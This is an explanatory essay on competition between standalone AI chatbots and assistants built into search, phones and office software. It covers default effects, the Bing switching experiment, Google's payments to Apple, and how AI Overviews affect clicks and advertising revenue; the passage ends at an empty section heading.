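# Chatbots against assistants built into search and office software: competition, serving costs and developer business models

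## The argument that search and office software will absorb the chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot is a product that people open to put any question or task to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini app. An embedded assistant is a language model inside a product that people use for something else, such as a search page, a browser or a word processor. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises inside Word, Excel and Outlook. Since 2023 analysts, investors and the companies themselves have disagreed about whether embedded assistants will replace standalone chatbots.

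Language models read and write in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and developers set most of their prices per million tokens. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Every answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, whereas an extra user of most earlier consumer software cost almost nothing. Developers also sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model for a fee. Much of the computing takes place in the data centres of cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power and resell software that runs on it.

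OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, which train some of the most capable models available. Neither had a large consumer product before its chatbot. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Amazon are incumbents, meaning that each already had a very large user base in a related product. Google is also a frontier developer, which puts it on both sides of the dispute.

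| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini app | Copilot app |
| Main home for an embedded assistant | Other companies' products | Other companies' products | Search, Android, office software | Microsoft 365, Windows |
| Models | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and others |
| Computing power | Mostly from partners | Mostly from partners | Own data centres and chips | Own data centres |

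### From ChatGPT's launch to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its popularity led Google executives to declare a "code red" and call the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, out of retirement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's house of cards seems primed to collapse*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, added a chatbot to Bing the same week and began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to large companies in November 2023. Google released AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024 and AI Mode, a conversational version of its search page, in 2025. In June 2024, Apple announced that ChatGPT would work inside its voice assistant Siri and its Writing Tools. Sacra's *OpenAI Competes for Default Interface* treats this as the start of OpenAI's contest with the owners of operating systems.

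Opinion turned against OpenAI in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 outscored OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks. ChatGPT remained the most popular chatbot, but its share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, according to Apptopia figures in Fortune (2026).

During 2026 the assistants built into search and office software grew and began to merge with the products around them. In July Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid seats, or individual user licences, for Microsoft 365 Copilot (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). The same month Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described AI Overviews and AI Mode as one search experience in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. By November Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described both as becoming a single product with ordinary search. Google's separate chatbot,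 the Gemini app, also grew, passing a billion users in October, 350 million more than a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

By then the companies were also fighting over agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping instead of only answering questions. Meta had launched an agent called Muse, and Amazon blocked it in September. The technology newsletter Stratechery followed the episode closely.

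### The displacement argument

One of the clearest statements of the case comes from the technology analyst Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?* Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with models of roughly equal ability. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has no older product through which to distribute its model and no older business to pay for it, in one of the most capital-intensive industries there has ever been. Evans leaves the outcome open. Others go further, and the full argument runs like this:

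1. Incumbents reach users at almost no extra cost. Google can switch on an assistant in a search page or a phone that people already use, and make it the default, the option a user gets without choosing. A new company has to win people over one at a time. Samsung expected 800 million mobile devices to carry its "Galaxy AI" features in 2026, and Quartz notes that Gemini powers most of those features. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* extends the point to office software, operating systems and shops.

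2. A good enough embedded assistant replaces a separate chatbot. Quartz places the threshold at the moment when the default "stops feeling like a compromise". Evans gives two reasons to think it is low. Chatbots are hard to tell apart, since each is a box for input and a box for output. And most people use them lightly: 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day.

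3. Incumbents can serve it more cheaply. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so fewer suppliers take a margin along the way. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, credits this "full-stack approach" for results across the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made a narrower claim, that a small Microsoft model handles common Excel tasks about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for less money.

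4. They can fund it from other income. Alphabet, Google's parent, had an operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and search and related advertising brought in $63.35 billion of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A company in that position can cover an assistant's losses with profits from elsewhere, a practice known as cross-subsidy. OpenAI has had to raise capital and lean on its partners' balance sheets.

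5. Developers depend on the same companies for computing power and sales. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and it books the cloud providers' cut as a sales and marketing cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. The holders of its non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners", in the words of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to go public. OpenAI has long had Microsoft as investor, supplier and reseller. Nadella, meanwhile, tells Microsoft's customers that "every model is substitutable".

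The conclusion is that a standalone general-purpose chatbot cannot stay a profitable business.

Cheap distribution and adequate quality are supposed to take away the chatbot's users. Low costs and outside income are supposed to hold down the price that the remaining users will pay, because a rival can offer something similar for free. Dependence on partners then limits the developer's alternatives, since a developer that turns from consumers to businesses must rent computing from the same companies and sell through them. The argument depends most on the second premise, adequate quality, because an assistant on every phone does no harm to ChatGPT if people keep opening ChatGPT as well, a habit economists call multihoming.

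The conclusion also concerns only the chatbot as a product. A developer could lose its consumer chatbot and still have a good business selling API access. Embedded assistants need not be the only cause of that loss, since Google can promote the Gemini app, a general-purpose chatbot, from the same search pages and phones.

### Two older ideas behind the dispute

In *Profiting from technological innovation*, the economist Teece (1986) asked why inventors often earn less from an invention than imitators, customers and suppliers do. He pointed to complementary assets, the other things a product needs before it can make money, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. If patents or secrecy protect an invention well, the inventor has time to build or hire these. If rivals can copy it easily, profit tends to go to whoever already owns the assets that are scarce and hard to replace.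 Teece's revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes the standard example, the CAT scanner, at length. The British company EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply, while General Electric and another American firm, Technicare, already sold and maintained medical equipment. EMI lost its lead within six years and was out of the business within eight. Teece also warns that a partner who supplies the scarce asset may learn the technology and become a competitor. When the argument is applied to chatbots, the model corresponds to the scanner, and the search page, the office contract and the data centre correspond to the hospital sales force. How well the analogy fits depends on how easily rivals can copy a frontier model.

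*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) studies markets where a product gains value as more people use it, so a newcomer normally needs something revolutionary to break in. In platform envelopment, a company from a neighbouring market enters by copying the target's product and bundling the copy with its own, for customers the two already share. RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming media software in 1998, but it rapidly lost share when Microsoft put its own media player into Windows, with no major improvement in function. A simple model shows why this works. Suppose two monopolists sell one product each, and buyers' valuations of each product are spread evenly and independently between zero and some maximum. Each seller charges half the maximum and sells to half of all buyers. One of them, the attacker, then adds a copy of the other's product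 and sells the pair only as a bundle, at the sum of the two old prices. The target keeps only the quarter of buyers who value its product at more than half the maximum and the attacker's at less than half. It loses half its customers even though the attacker has not cut its prices. The result requires the attacker to stop selling its original product alone, because otherwise people can ignore the bundle. The model also leaves out the cost of serving each customer, which is substantial for a language model.

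### The case for the standalone chatbot

A company with a vast user base and plenty of money has often used envelopment to enter a neighbouring market without driving out its target. Eisenmann and colleagues collected 42 attempts and judged how each had turned out by 2010. In four the attacker largely or fully displaced the target, in 30 it entered the market while the target held its position, and in eight it failed or was doing badly. Google made five of those eight attempts, including Google Video against YouTube and Orkut against Facebook. The cases are illustrations, not a random sample, and a few of the judgments are out of date. Google's Chrome browser, for example, was among the 30 but later displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

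Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI* bases the opposing case on habit. The head of a cloud company can order engineers to move off a supplier's chips, and an app developer can change models to save money, but the habits of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users can only change person by person. A company's position therefore grows stronger with its number of separate users, even if each of them could leave in a moment. The precedent is Google Search, which people kept choosing although a competitor was always one click away. On this account, Google's payments for default placement were a result of its popularity, not the cause. Stratechery is still nervous about the conclusion, because Google has the resources for a war of attrition and OpenAI had left itself exposed by putting off advertising, the one source of income that grows with a non-paying audience.

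Brand and stored memory both help a chatbot keep its users. A familiar name matters more when products look alike, and many people use "ChatGPT" to mean any chatbot. Memory stores a user's earlier conversations and preferences, and anyone who leaves has to start again. Evans accepts that memory makes people less likely to switch but denies that it is a network effect, because one person's stored history doesn't benefit anyone else. Memory also does little for someone who uses a chatbot only twice a week.

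Better models would also help frontier developers by keeping the built-in default inferior for some tasks. An assistant that is good enough for finding a recipe may not be good enough for a day's programming, and if these developers keep widening the range of tasks that people hand over, the standard for "good enough" in the second premise keeps rising. Evans knows of no mechanism that would give one developer a permanent lead, but names two that might yet appear: models that keep learning from use, and large advantages from private data.

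Incumbents also have existing revenue to lose. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and a complete answer can remove the reason to click. Microsoft charges for office software by the person, so an assistant that did the work of several employees could reduce the number of licences it sells. Companies in this position may hold an embedded assistant back, or place it where it least harms existing sales, while a developer with no such sales to protect can build the best product it knows how to. Evans grants that incumbents must be able to disrupt themselves, and adds that people stopped doubting Google's ability in AI long ago.

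*Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), by the economic consultancy Charles River Associates, examined worldwide mobile-app data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found little sign that they were dividing a fixed number of users, as both sides tend to assume. Major launches mostly enlarged the whole category. But app data leave out the answers people read on a search page or inside a document, which are what would draw users away from chatbots if the displacement argument is right. A growing market can also hide competition for users until growth slows.

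Winning this competition may also be worth little. People often compare ChatGPT with Netscape, the early web browser that Microsoft overwhelmed by building Internet Explorer into Windows. Evans points out that Microsoft's victory in browsers turned out not to matter much, because the valuable consumer internet businesses developed elsewhere.

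## How much being the default is worth

A company that owns a phone system, a browser or a messaging app can put an assistant in front of people in four ways. It can preinstall the assistant on new devices. It can make the assistant the default, so that it responds when someone types a question into a browser's address bar or holds down a phone's power button. It can add a prominent button that keeps the assistant in view while the user does something else. It can also give the assistant access to data and device functions, so that it can read messages and calendars or operate other apps.

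| Placement | Example | What someone who prefers a rival must do |
|---|---|---|
| Preinstallation | The Gemini app on a new Android phone | Download another app |
| Default setting | Gemini answering a long press of the power button | Find the setting and change it |
| Prominent button | The Gemini button in Chrome, the Meta AI button in WhatsApp | Ignore the button and open another product |
| Access to data and functions | Siri acting on a message or a calendar entry | Often nothing works, because the phone's maker controls access |

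Access to data such as messages changes what an assistant can do. If only the phone maker's assistant can find an address in an old message, people may have good reason to prefer it, even when they can choose freely among assistants. Preinstallation, defaults and buttons don't change the product, but they influence which assistant people use through their habits and what they know about the alternatives.

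### Why people keep a default

Most of the evidence on defaults comes from search engines. People may keep the search engine they start with because they like it best. They may also keep it because they never think about the matter, because changing a setting is a nuisance, or because they wrongly believe that the alternative is worse than it is. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, put all of these explanations into one model of the choice between Google and Microsoft's Bing. In the model, the share of people who end up with the search engine that their browser did not give them is:

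share = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the fraction of people who never consider switching, and the rest are attentive. Δ is how much better the alternative seems than the default (negative if it seems worse). σ is the one-time cost of switching, and δ is the weight people give to the next two weeks relative to the present two, so σ(1 − δ) spreads that cost over all the time they will spend with the new search engine. S turns the result into the proportion of attentive people who would switch, given that tastes vary. Suppose φ is 34%, the economists' estimate, and half of the attentive people prefer the alternative. Its share is then 0.66 × 0.5, or 33%, although half of everyone might prefer it.

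### Paying people to try Bing

The economists began a field experiment in March 2024 to distinguish between the explanations. They recruited American adults who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge browser on a computer, and 1,461 completed the experiment. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The economists randomly assigned these Google users to a control group, whose behaviour did not change, or to one of three treatments.

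| Group | Treatment | What it isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Choose a default search engine, with step-by-step help | Inattention and switching effort, without any new experience of Bing | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Take $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then make an active choice | Experience of Bing, by comparison with the active choice group | At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those then chose to stay |
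| Default change | Take $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | Experience and inattention together | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of their searches after two months |

Almost everyone in the active choice group picked Google again, so they had not stayed with it because of inattention or the effort of switching. But 14% of Bing users moved to Google when the economists asked them to choose, so a choice screen on every browser could raise Google's overall share.

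Many people had only a weak preference for Google. An offer of one dollar was enough to give Bing 31% of searches in the group that received it. Ten dollars raised the figure to 64% and twenty-five dollars to 74%, which leaves about a quarter of searches with people who would not give up Google even for that amount. People were paid to use Bing for only two weeks, but in the last week of the experiment it still had 22% of searches across the whole switch bonus group, including people who had refused the money. Its share was 2.5% in the active choice group, which had not had the two weeks' experience of Bing.

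Allcott and colleagues interpret this mainly as learning. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating from people who accepted $10 started at −1.43 and rose by 0.53. Their rating of Bing's AI chat rose by 0.64, one of the largest changes for any feature. Of those who chose to stay and answered an exit survey, 66% said Bing was better than expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The second answer suggests another explanation, since people can get used to a product without finding it better than they expected. Under either explanation, some people would choose to stay with a product after using it for a while.

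In a further test, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page for half of the people with the $10 offer, so that the least relevant came first. They rated Bing lower than the others did, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Making a search engine noticeably worse may therefore drive away few of the people already using it, which gives some support to the claim that an embedded assistant only has to be good enough.

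The default change group shows the effect of inattention. People in this group used Bing for two days, and two months later Bing had 46% of their searches, compared with 35% among people who completed the two-week offer and then made an active choice. In the exit survey, 42% of those who had stayed with Bing said they forgot to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. The comparison between the groups is rough, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, and the extra people probably liked Google more to begin with.

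The economists used the estimated model to simulate changes to the whole American desktop market. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs together would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. A choice screen when people first install Chrome would add only 1.3 points. If Bing became the default on every browser, it would gain 39 points, but users would lose the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many would be left with a search engine they like less. Making Bing the default and showing a choice screen some time later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. These results suggest that defaults have a lasting effect mainly because they keep people from ever trying the alternative.

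The experiment covered only computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and they had signed up for paid surveys. They also had to use one browser and, mostly, one search engine. Microsoft supplied Bing's internal search data. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

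### What Google paid

The US government's antitrust case against Google revealed how much the company spent on defaults. Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021, about $18 billion of it to Apple, according to New York Times reporting cited in Laptop Mag's *$26.3 Billion* (2024). The rest went to phone makers such as Samsung and Motorola, mobile carriers, and browser companies such as Mozilla and Opera. Most of these payments were a share of Google's advertising revenue from the searches each partner sent. An economist testifying for Google said Apple received 36% of that revenue for searches in its Safari browser. At that rate, $18 billion would mean Google earned about $50 billion from Safari searches.

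Google stands to lose far more from a rival's default than from an open choice, which helps explain why it pays Apple so much. Only 1.2% of Google users would leave if made to choose a search engine, but without the deal, Apple could have made Bing the default or built its own search engine. The court's 2024 ruling cites an internal Google estimate that it would lose 60 to 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if it lost the default there. The experiment suggests a smaller loss on computers, though still a much larger one than an open choice would cause.

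The size of Google's payments to Apple is a poor measure of how many users the default gained for Google, because Google paid a percentage on every search through Safari, including searches by people who would have used Google anyway. This partly supports Stratechery's view that the payments followed from Google's popularity. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) nevertheless describes the agreements as having frozen the market by keeping rivals from the most efficient ways of reaching users. Google may still pay for placement, including for the Gemini app, but may no longer demand exclusivity or tie the payments to terms of more than a year.

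### Assistants on phones, in browsers and in messaging apps

Google has placed Gemini on phones and in its Chrome browser. On many Android phones, including Samsung's recent Galaxy models, a long press of the side or power button opens it. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since that January to preinstall Gemini, much as it had long paid for search placement. In September 2025 Google began giving American users of Chrome on computers a button that opens Gemini, which can answer questions about the page on the screen. A separate chatbot can do that only if the user copies the text over or installs other software.

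Rijo reports that the Gemini app has a billion monthly users. Some sought the app out and others found it on a new phone, so the total doesn't show how much being preinstalled contributed. It also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's usual figure for ChatGPT, which counts weekly users. Someone who tries Gemini once a month is in Google's count but would usually be missing from a weekly one.

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that a billion people a month were using it across the company's apps. Meta did not have to persuade these people to install anything. The figure is weak evidence that they had given up another chatbot, because a monthly count includes people who tapped a button in WhatsApp once as well as people who ask questions every day.

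On Apple devices, the assistant that users see and the model behind it can come from different companies. Under a 2024 agreement with OpenAI, Apple added ChatGPT to Siri that December, but Siri remained the default. It took requests first and could offer to pass them to ChatGPT. When Apple announced the agreement, Bloomberg reported that neither company was paying the other, and that Apple thought exposure on its devices was worth at least as much to OpenAI as money.

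In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to build Apple's next models on Gemini. In June Apple presented a new Siri that runs partly on Gemini-powered models, according to Bhatia's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* (2026). Apple's software chief briefed the press the same day, as reported in Miller's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (2026). Apple released the new Siri to the public on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the year's main iPhone update, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026).

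ChatGPT kept a place in the redesign of Siri. In June, Mendes (2026) reported in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that Siri's new app opens with Siri selected but lets the user switch quickly to ChatGPT. Rumours before Apple's announcement had suggested that users would be able to add other chatbots too, but Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that this feature was missing. OpenAI therefore still had an advantage over Anthropic on the iPhone, though a smaller one than before, because Siri's stronger model can answer more of the difficult questions that had needed ChatGPT's help.

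Google pays Apple for search, but under the Siri agreement Apple is thought to pay Google. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year to use a Gemini model, a small fraction of what Google pays Apple for search. The search deal brings Google users to whom it can show advertisements, and it shares the proceeds with Apple. Apple keeps the users when Google only supplies a component of Siri. The new Siri may therefore take people away from ChatGPT without bringing them to the Gemini app, and Apple, which did not have to buy the default position on the iPhone, gets the most value from it.

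### From search engines to chatbots

The search experiment does not apply directly to chatbots, because in search the best-known product also held most of the defaults. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, but Google, Apple and Meta control the phones, browsers and messaging apps. The active choice result suggests that most people shown a neutral list of assistants would pick the one they already use, which for many is ChatGPT. The switch bonus result is less favorable to OpenAI, because a default on the phone could give Gemini or Siri the trial period that Bing never had, and some ChatGPT users would probably find the alternative better than they expected.

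An address bar also sends each query to one search engine, whereas a phone can hold ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini side by side. People can try another chatbot without changing any settings, and can use it for one task while keeping the first for everything else. A default is therefore less of a barrier to discovering rivals, and a person who lets Siri set a timer may still use ChatGPT to draft letters. The experiment provides little evidence about such behaviour, since the economists set out to study people who relied on a single search engine.

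Switching costs were negligible in the search experiment. They are likely to be higher for chatbots, because chatbots store memories about their users and people get used to how a chatbot writes. This makes ChatGPT users less likely to switch to an embedded assistant, but it will also make people less likely to leave an embedded assistant if it is the first one they use regularly. A phone maker's assistant with access to messages and photographs starts with much of a new user's history, which a separate chatbot would take a long time to accumulate.

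Most evidence on how people substitute between models comes from software developers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used daily records from January to April 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. The records cover the release of three models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, developers used its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less, but they did not obviously reduce their use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek or Meta. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users rapidly without an obvious loss to any of the models Fradkin compared it with. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same, but it was free at first, which limits what one can conclude.

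Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter, where changing model takes little effort, even though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on one widely used programming test (60.4% against 72.9%). If models were interchangeable, each release should have drawn requests away from its rivals. Fradkin suggests that the loyalty may come from qualities that benchmarks miss, from brand, or from the way programming tools have adapted to a particular model. Comparing usage before and after a release cannot distinguish between these explanations, and other events in the same weeks could have hidden some switching.

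Fradkin also found multihoming in all four popular apps he examined, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters. Each app sent requests to several models. This doesn't show that individuals multihome, because each user might stick to one model while different users prefer different ones.

At the end of 2025, a larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), replaced this preliminary work and found shallower multihoming. It added records of businesses buying models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of the firms that used several sent over 90% of their requests to one. The economists interpreted this as experimenting with alternatives while relying on a favourite. The true amount of multihoming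 was probably higher, because Azure did not sell Anthropic's models during the period. A company that used OpenAI's models there and bought Claude from Amazon would look like a single-model customer.

Neither study observed people using ChatGPT or the Gemini app. Developers who compare prices and test scores for a living are also more attentive than most phone owners. If even they settle on one model while trying others, consumers may well do the same, and having several chatbot apps on a phone would then be weak evidence that its owner uses them equally.

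Defaults probably matter most for people who ask only occasional questions. They have little stored history to lose and little reason to compare answers, much like the people who would switch search engines for a dollar. Most ChatGPT users belong to this group, by Evans's figures. Someone who works in ChatGPT for hours opens it on purpose and is more likely to notice a worse answer. An embedded assistant could therefore take many of ChatGPT's users but a much smaller share of its total use.

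## Answers inside the search page

People could ask Google many of the occasional questions they ask ChatGPT. Since 2024, Google has shown written answers to a growing share of these questions at the top of its results, so searchers get an assistant without having to choose one.

### From a query to a written answer

A language model working alone writes from patterns it learned in training. It has no access to this morning's news, and it can produce false statements in confident prose. Search engines reduce both problems by giving the model relevant web pages along with the question, a method that researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. The steps are roughly these:

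1. Before anyone searches, programs called crawlers copy web pages, and the search engine files the copies in an index that records which words and subjects appear where.
2. When a query arrives, ranking systems pick out the pages in the index that are most likely to help. In AI Mode, Google first splits a complicated question into several narrower searches and runs them at the same time.
3. Another system decides whether a written answer would improve the page. If not, the searcher sees only ordinary results.
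4. The model receives the question together with material from the chosen pages and generates a reply.
5. The search engine adds links to supporting pages and shows the reply to the searcher.

Google uses a custom Gemini model for AI Overviews, alongside its ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google describes the linked pages as "top web results". It says it shows overviews when they add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in their quality. It acknowledges withholding them on some queries but does not publish the topics or thresholds.

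Google loses little advertising revenue by answering a question about the height of Mount Everest on the search page, because few advertisers want to appear beside it. It risks losing more when it answers a search for car insurance, where many advertisers want a place.

Retrieval does not prevent every error, because a model can misread a page or rely on a bad one. Soon after the American launch in May 2024, one overview included advice to put glue on pizza to hold the cheese in place, apparently taken from an old joke on Reddit.

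### The reach of AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview appears without the searcher asking for it. AI Mode is closer to a chatbot, in that people open it from the search page, ask a question and can ask follow-ups. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary searches, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

In May 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). Google also said that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, the advertising trade site PPC Land reported. By the middle of the year an overview appeared on about 40% of American searches, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026). The web analytics company Similarweb put the figure at 43%, up from 15% a year earlier.

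The user counts for AI Overviews and AI Mode measure different things. Anyone whose search produces an overview can count as a user of AI Overviews, including people who scroll past it. AI Mode's billion users are better evidence of interest, since most of them had to press something to get there. That evidence is still limited, because the count is monthly and Google shows the button to nearly everyone who searches. Google is now merging the two features, which will make their users harder to tell apart.

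### What a chatbot has to buy or build

Google already had a search index when it began writing answers, and it uses that index for both answers and ordinary results. Websites let Google's crawler in because they want visitors from search. Until 2026, a site could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up some of that traffic. Liu notes that rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic cannot offer comparable traffic, so they must pay for content that Google gets free.

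On 31 August 2026, following an order from the UK's competition regulator, Google began letting every website opt out of its AI overviews without a penalty in ordinary search, but almost none did. Liu examined 14,871 sites that already blocked at least one AI crawler and found that more than 99.5% still appeared in overviews a week later. A larger set of results pages showed no sign of departures by mid-November. Sites that refuse to supply training data apparently still want the links, and any that left would give up their place to a competitor. Eleven weeks is a short time, but so far Google does not seem to need to force sites to supply content for free.

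The same reasoning gives websites some motive to cooperate with ChatGPT, which also links to its sources, but the motive is weaker. Liu cites research in which people went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A developer can also use other companies' search services and content where it lacks its own. When OpenAI launched search inside ChatGPT in October 2024, it said it used outside search providers and content supplied directly by partners.

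Google also has fresher versions of some kinds of data. Shops send it their prices and stock, and businesses correct their opening hours on Google Maps because customers look there. A chatbot can read much of this on the web, but often later and in a less convenient form.

Query logs are harder to copy. They record what people typed, what they clicked and whether they returned straight to the results, so ranking systems can learn when the third result is better than the first. The 2024 ruling in the US antitrust case found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its search rivals combined. ChatGPT also accumulates a large log, and its conversations contain more detail about what a person wants, but they provide less evidence about which web page was best because users often don't open one.

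Google already has advertisers who bid in an auction when a search is valuable to them, so it can offer them space in AI Mode without having to recruit them. PPC Land describes several new formats, including sponsored links inside a list of recommendations and special offers from companies such as Gap and L'Oréal. OpenAI has had to build an advertising business for ChatGPT from scratch.

### What written answers do to clicks

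Advertising is also the main reason to doubt that Google can afford to answer questions directly, since people who get an answer may click on fewer advertisements. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, argues that this is already happening because readers who find the answer at the top no longer scroll down to the links and the advertisements among them.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center published an early measurement based on the browsing records of 900 American adults from that March. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures. The figures do not establish that the overviews caused the difference, because Google chooses which queries get one and may choose queries that would have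 led to fewer clicks anyway, such as simple questions of fact.

Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen addressed this problem with an experiment. In early 2026 they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a Chrome extension, which removed AI Overviews from the search page for a randomly chosen group. They reported in ProMarket that, over two weeks, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no click by 34.5%. Liu cites a second randomised experiment with a similar result. Overviews therefore do reduce visits to websites, by about as much as Pew's comparison suggested.

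Websites pay Google nothing for ordinary clicks, so a fall in those clicks does not directly reduce its income. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on advertisements, which is the most direct evidence against the claim that Google cannot afford to answer questions on the search page. But people click on advertisements much less often than on ordinary results, so an experiment of this size could miss a modest fall in advertising clicks. The experiment also covered only computers and did not test AI Mode.

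The study also found that people who saw overviews did not search more often than people who didn't, whereas Pichai credits both AI Overviews and AI Mode with increasing the number of searches. The people who saw overviews were also no happier with their searches, PPC Land reported. The study's two weeks may be too short for a better product to change how often people use it. But if overviews do not make searching more satisfying, they may do less to keep people from using ChatGPT than you would expect from their reach.

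Overviews may even help advertisers on shopping queries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) reports an analysis in which clicks on these queries moved from free listings to text and product advertisements. A reader who learns from a summary which running shoes suit flat feet still needs a shop, and the paid listings are close by. The analysis compared time periods and was not an experiment, so Google's other changes to the page could explain part of the shift.

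The longer-term danger for Google is that its answers weaken the websites they rely on. Up to 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website, according to an analysis by the research company SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review. Websites that lose visitors have less money and less reason to publish the pages needed for future answers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia, one of the sources they cite most. Many other sources, unlike Wikipedia, depend on advertising. Losing these pages would also harm chatbots that rely on them, so it would give ChatGPT no obvious advantage over search.

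### When an answer pays for itself

Whether Google gains by adding answers depends on four quantities, and a simplified calculation shows how they interact. Let Q₀ be the number of searches Google would get without written answers and Q₁ the number with them. Let r₀ and r₁ be the advertising revenue per search in each case, and c the extra cost of generating an answer. Adding answers pays if:

Q₁ × (r₁ − c) > Q₀ × r₀

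Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 1,000 searches lead to 50 ad clicks at $1 each, so Google earns $50. Suppose also that generating written answers for those searches costs $2. The table shows what happens if ad clicks stay the same, fall by 10% or fall by 30%.

| Ad clicks per 1,000 searches | Revenue less the cost of answers | Extra searches needed to break even | Or: searches that would otherwise have gone to a rival |
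|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $48 | 4% | 4% |
| 45 | $43 | 16% | 14% |
| 35 | $33 | 52% | 34% |

If advertising clicks hold steady, as they did in the experiment, the answers need to bring in only 4% more searches. If clicks fall by 30%, the number of searches has to rise by half. Higher prices per click would reduce the required increase in every row.

The last column assumes that answers keep existing searches from leaving but attract no new ones. In the middle row, answering is worthwhile if at least 14% of searches would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT or another rival. Google is better off earning 4.3 cents from a search it answers than losing that search to a chatbot and earning nothing. People who claim that Google cannot afford to answer usually compare today's revenue with revenue after the change, as though the searches would stay with Google either way.

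Queries also differ widely from the averages. Many searches carry no advertisements, so answering them costs Google only the computing, with no lost ad revenue. Google can introduce answers on those searches first and be more careful with searches for hotels and insurance. It has less room to choose as people move into AI Mode, where every question gets a written reply.

### Search revenue since the answers arrived

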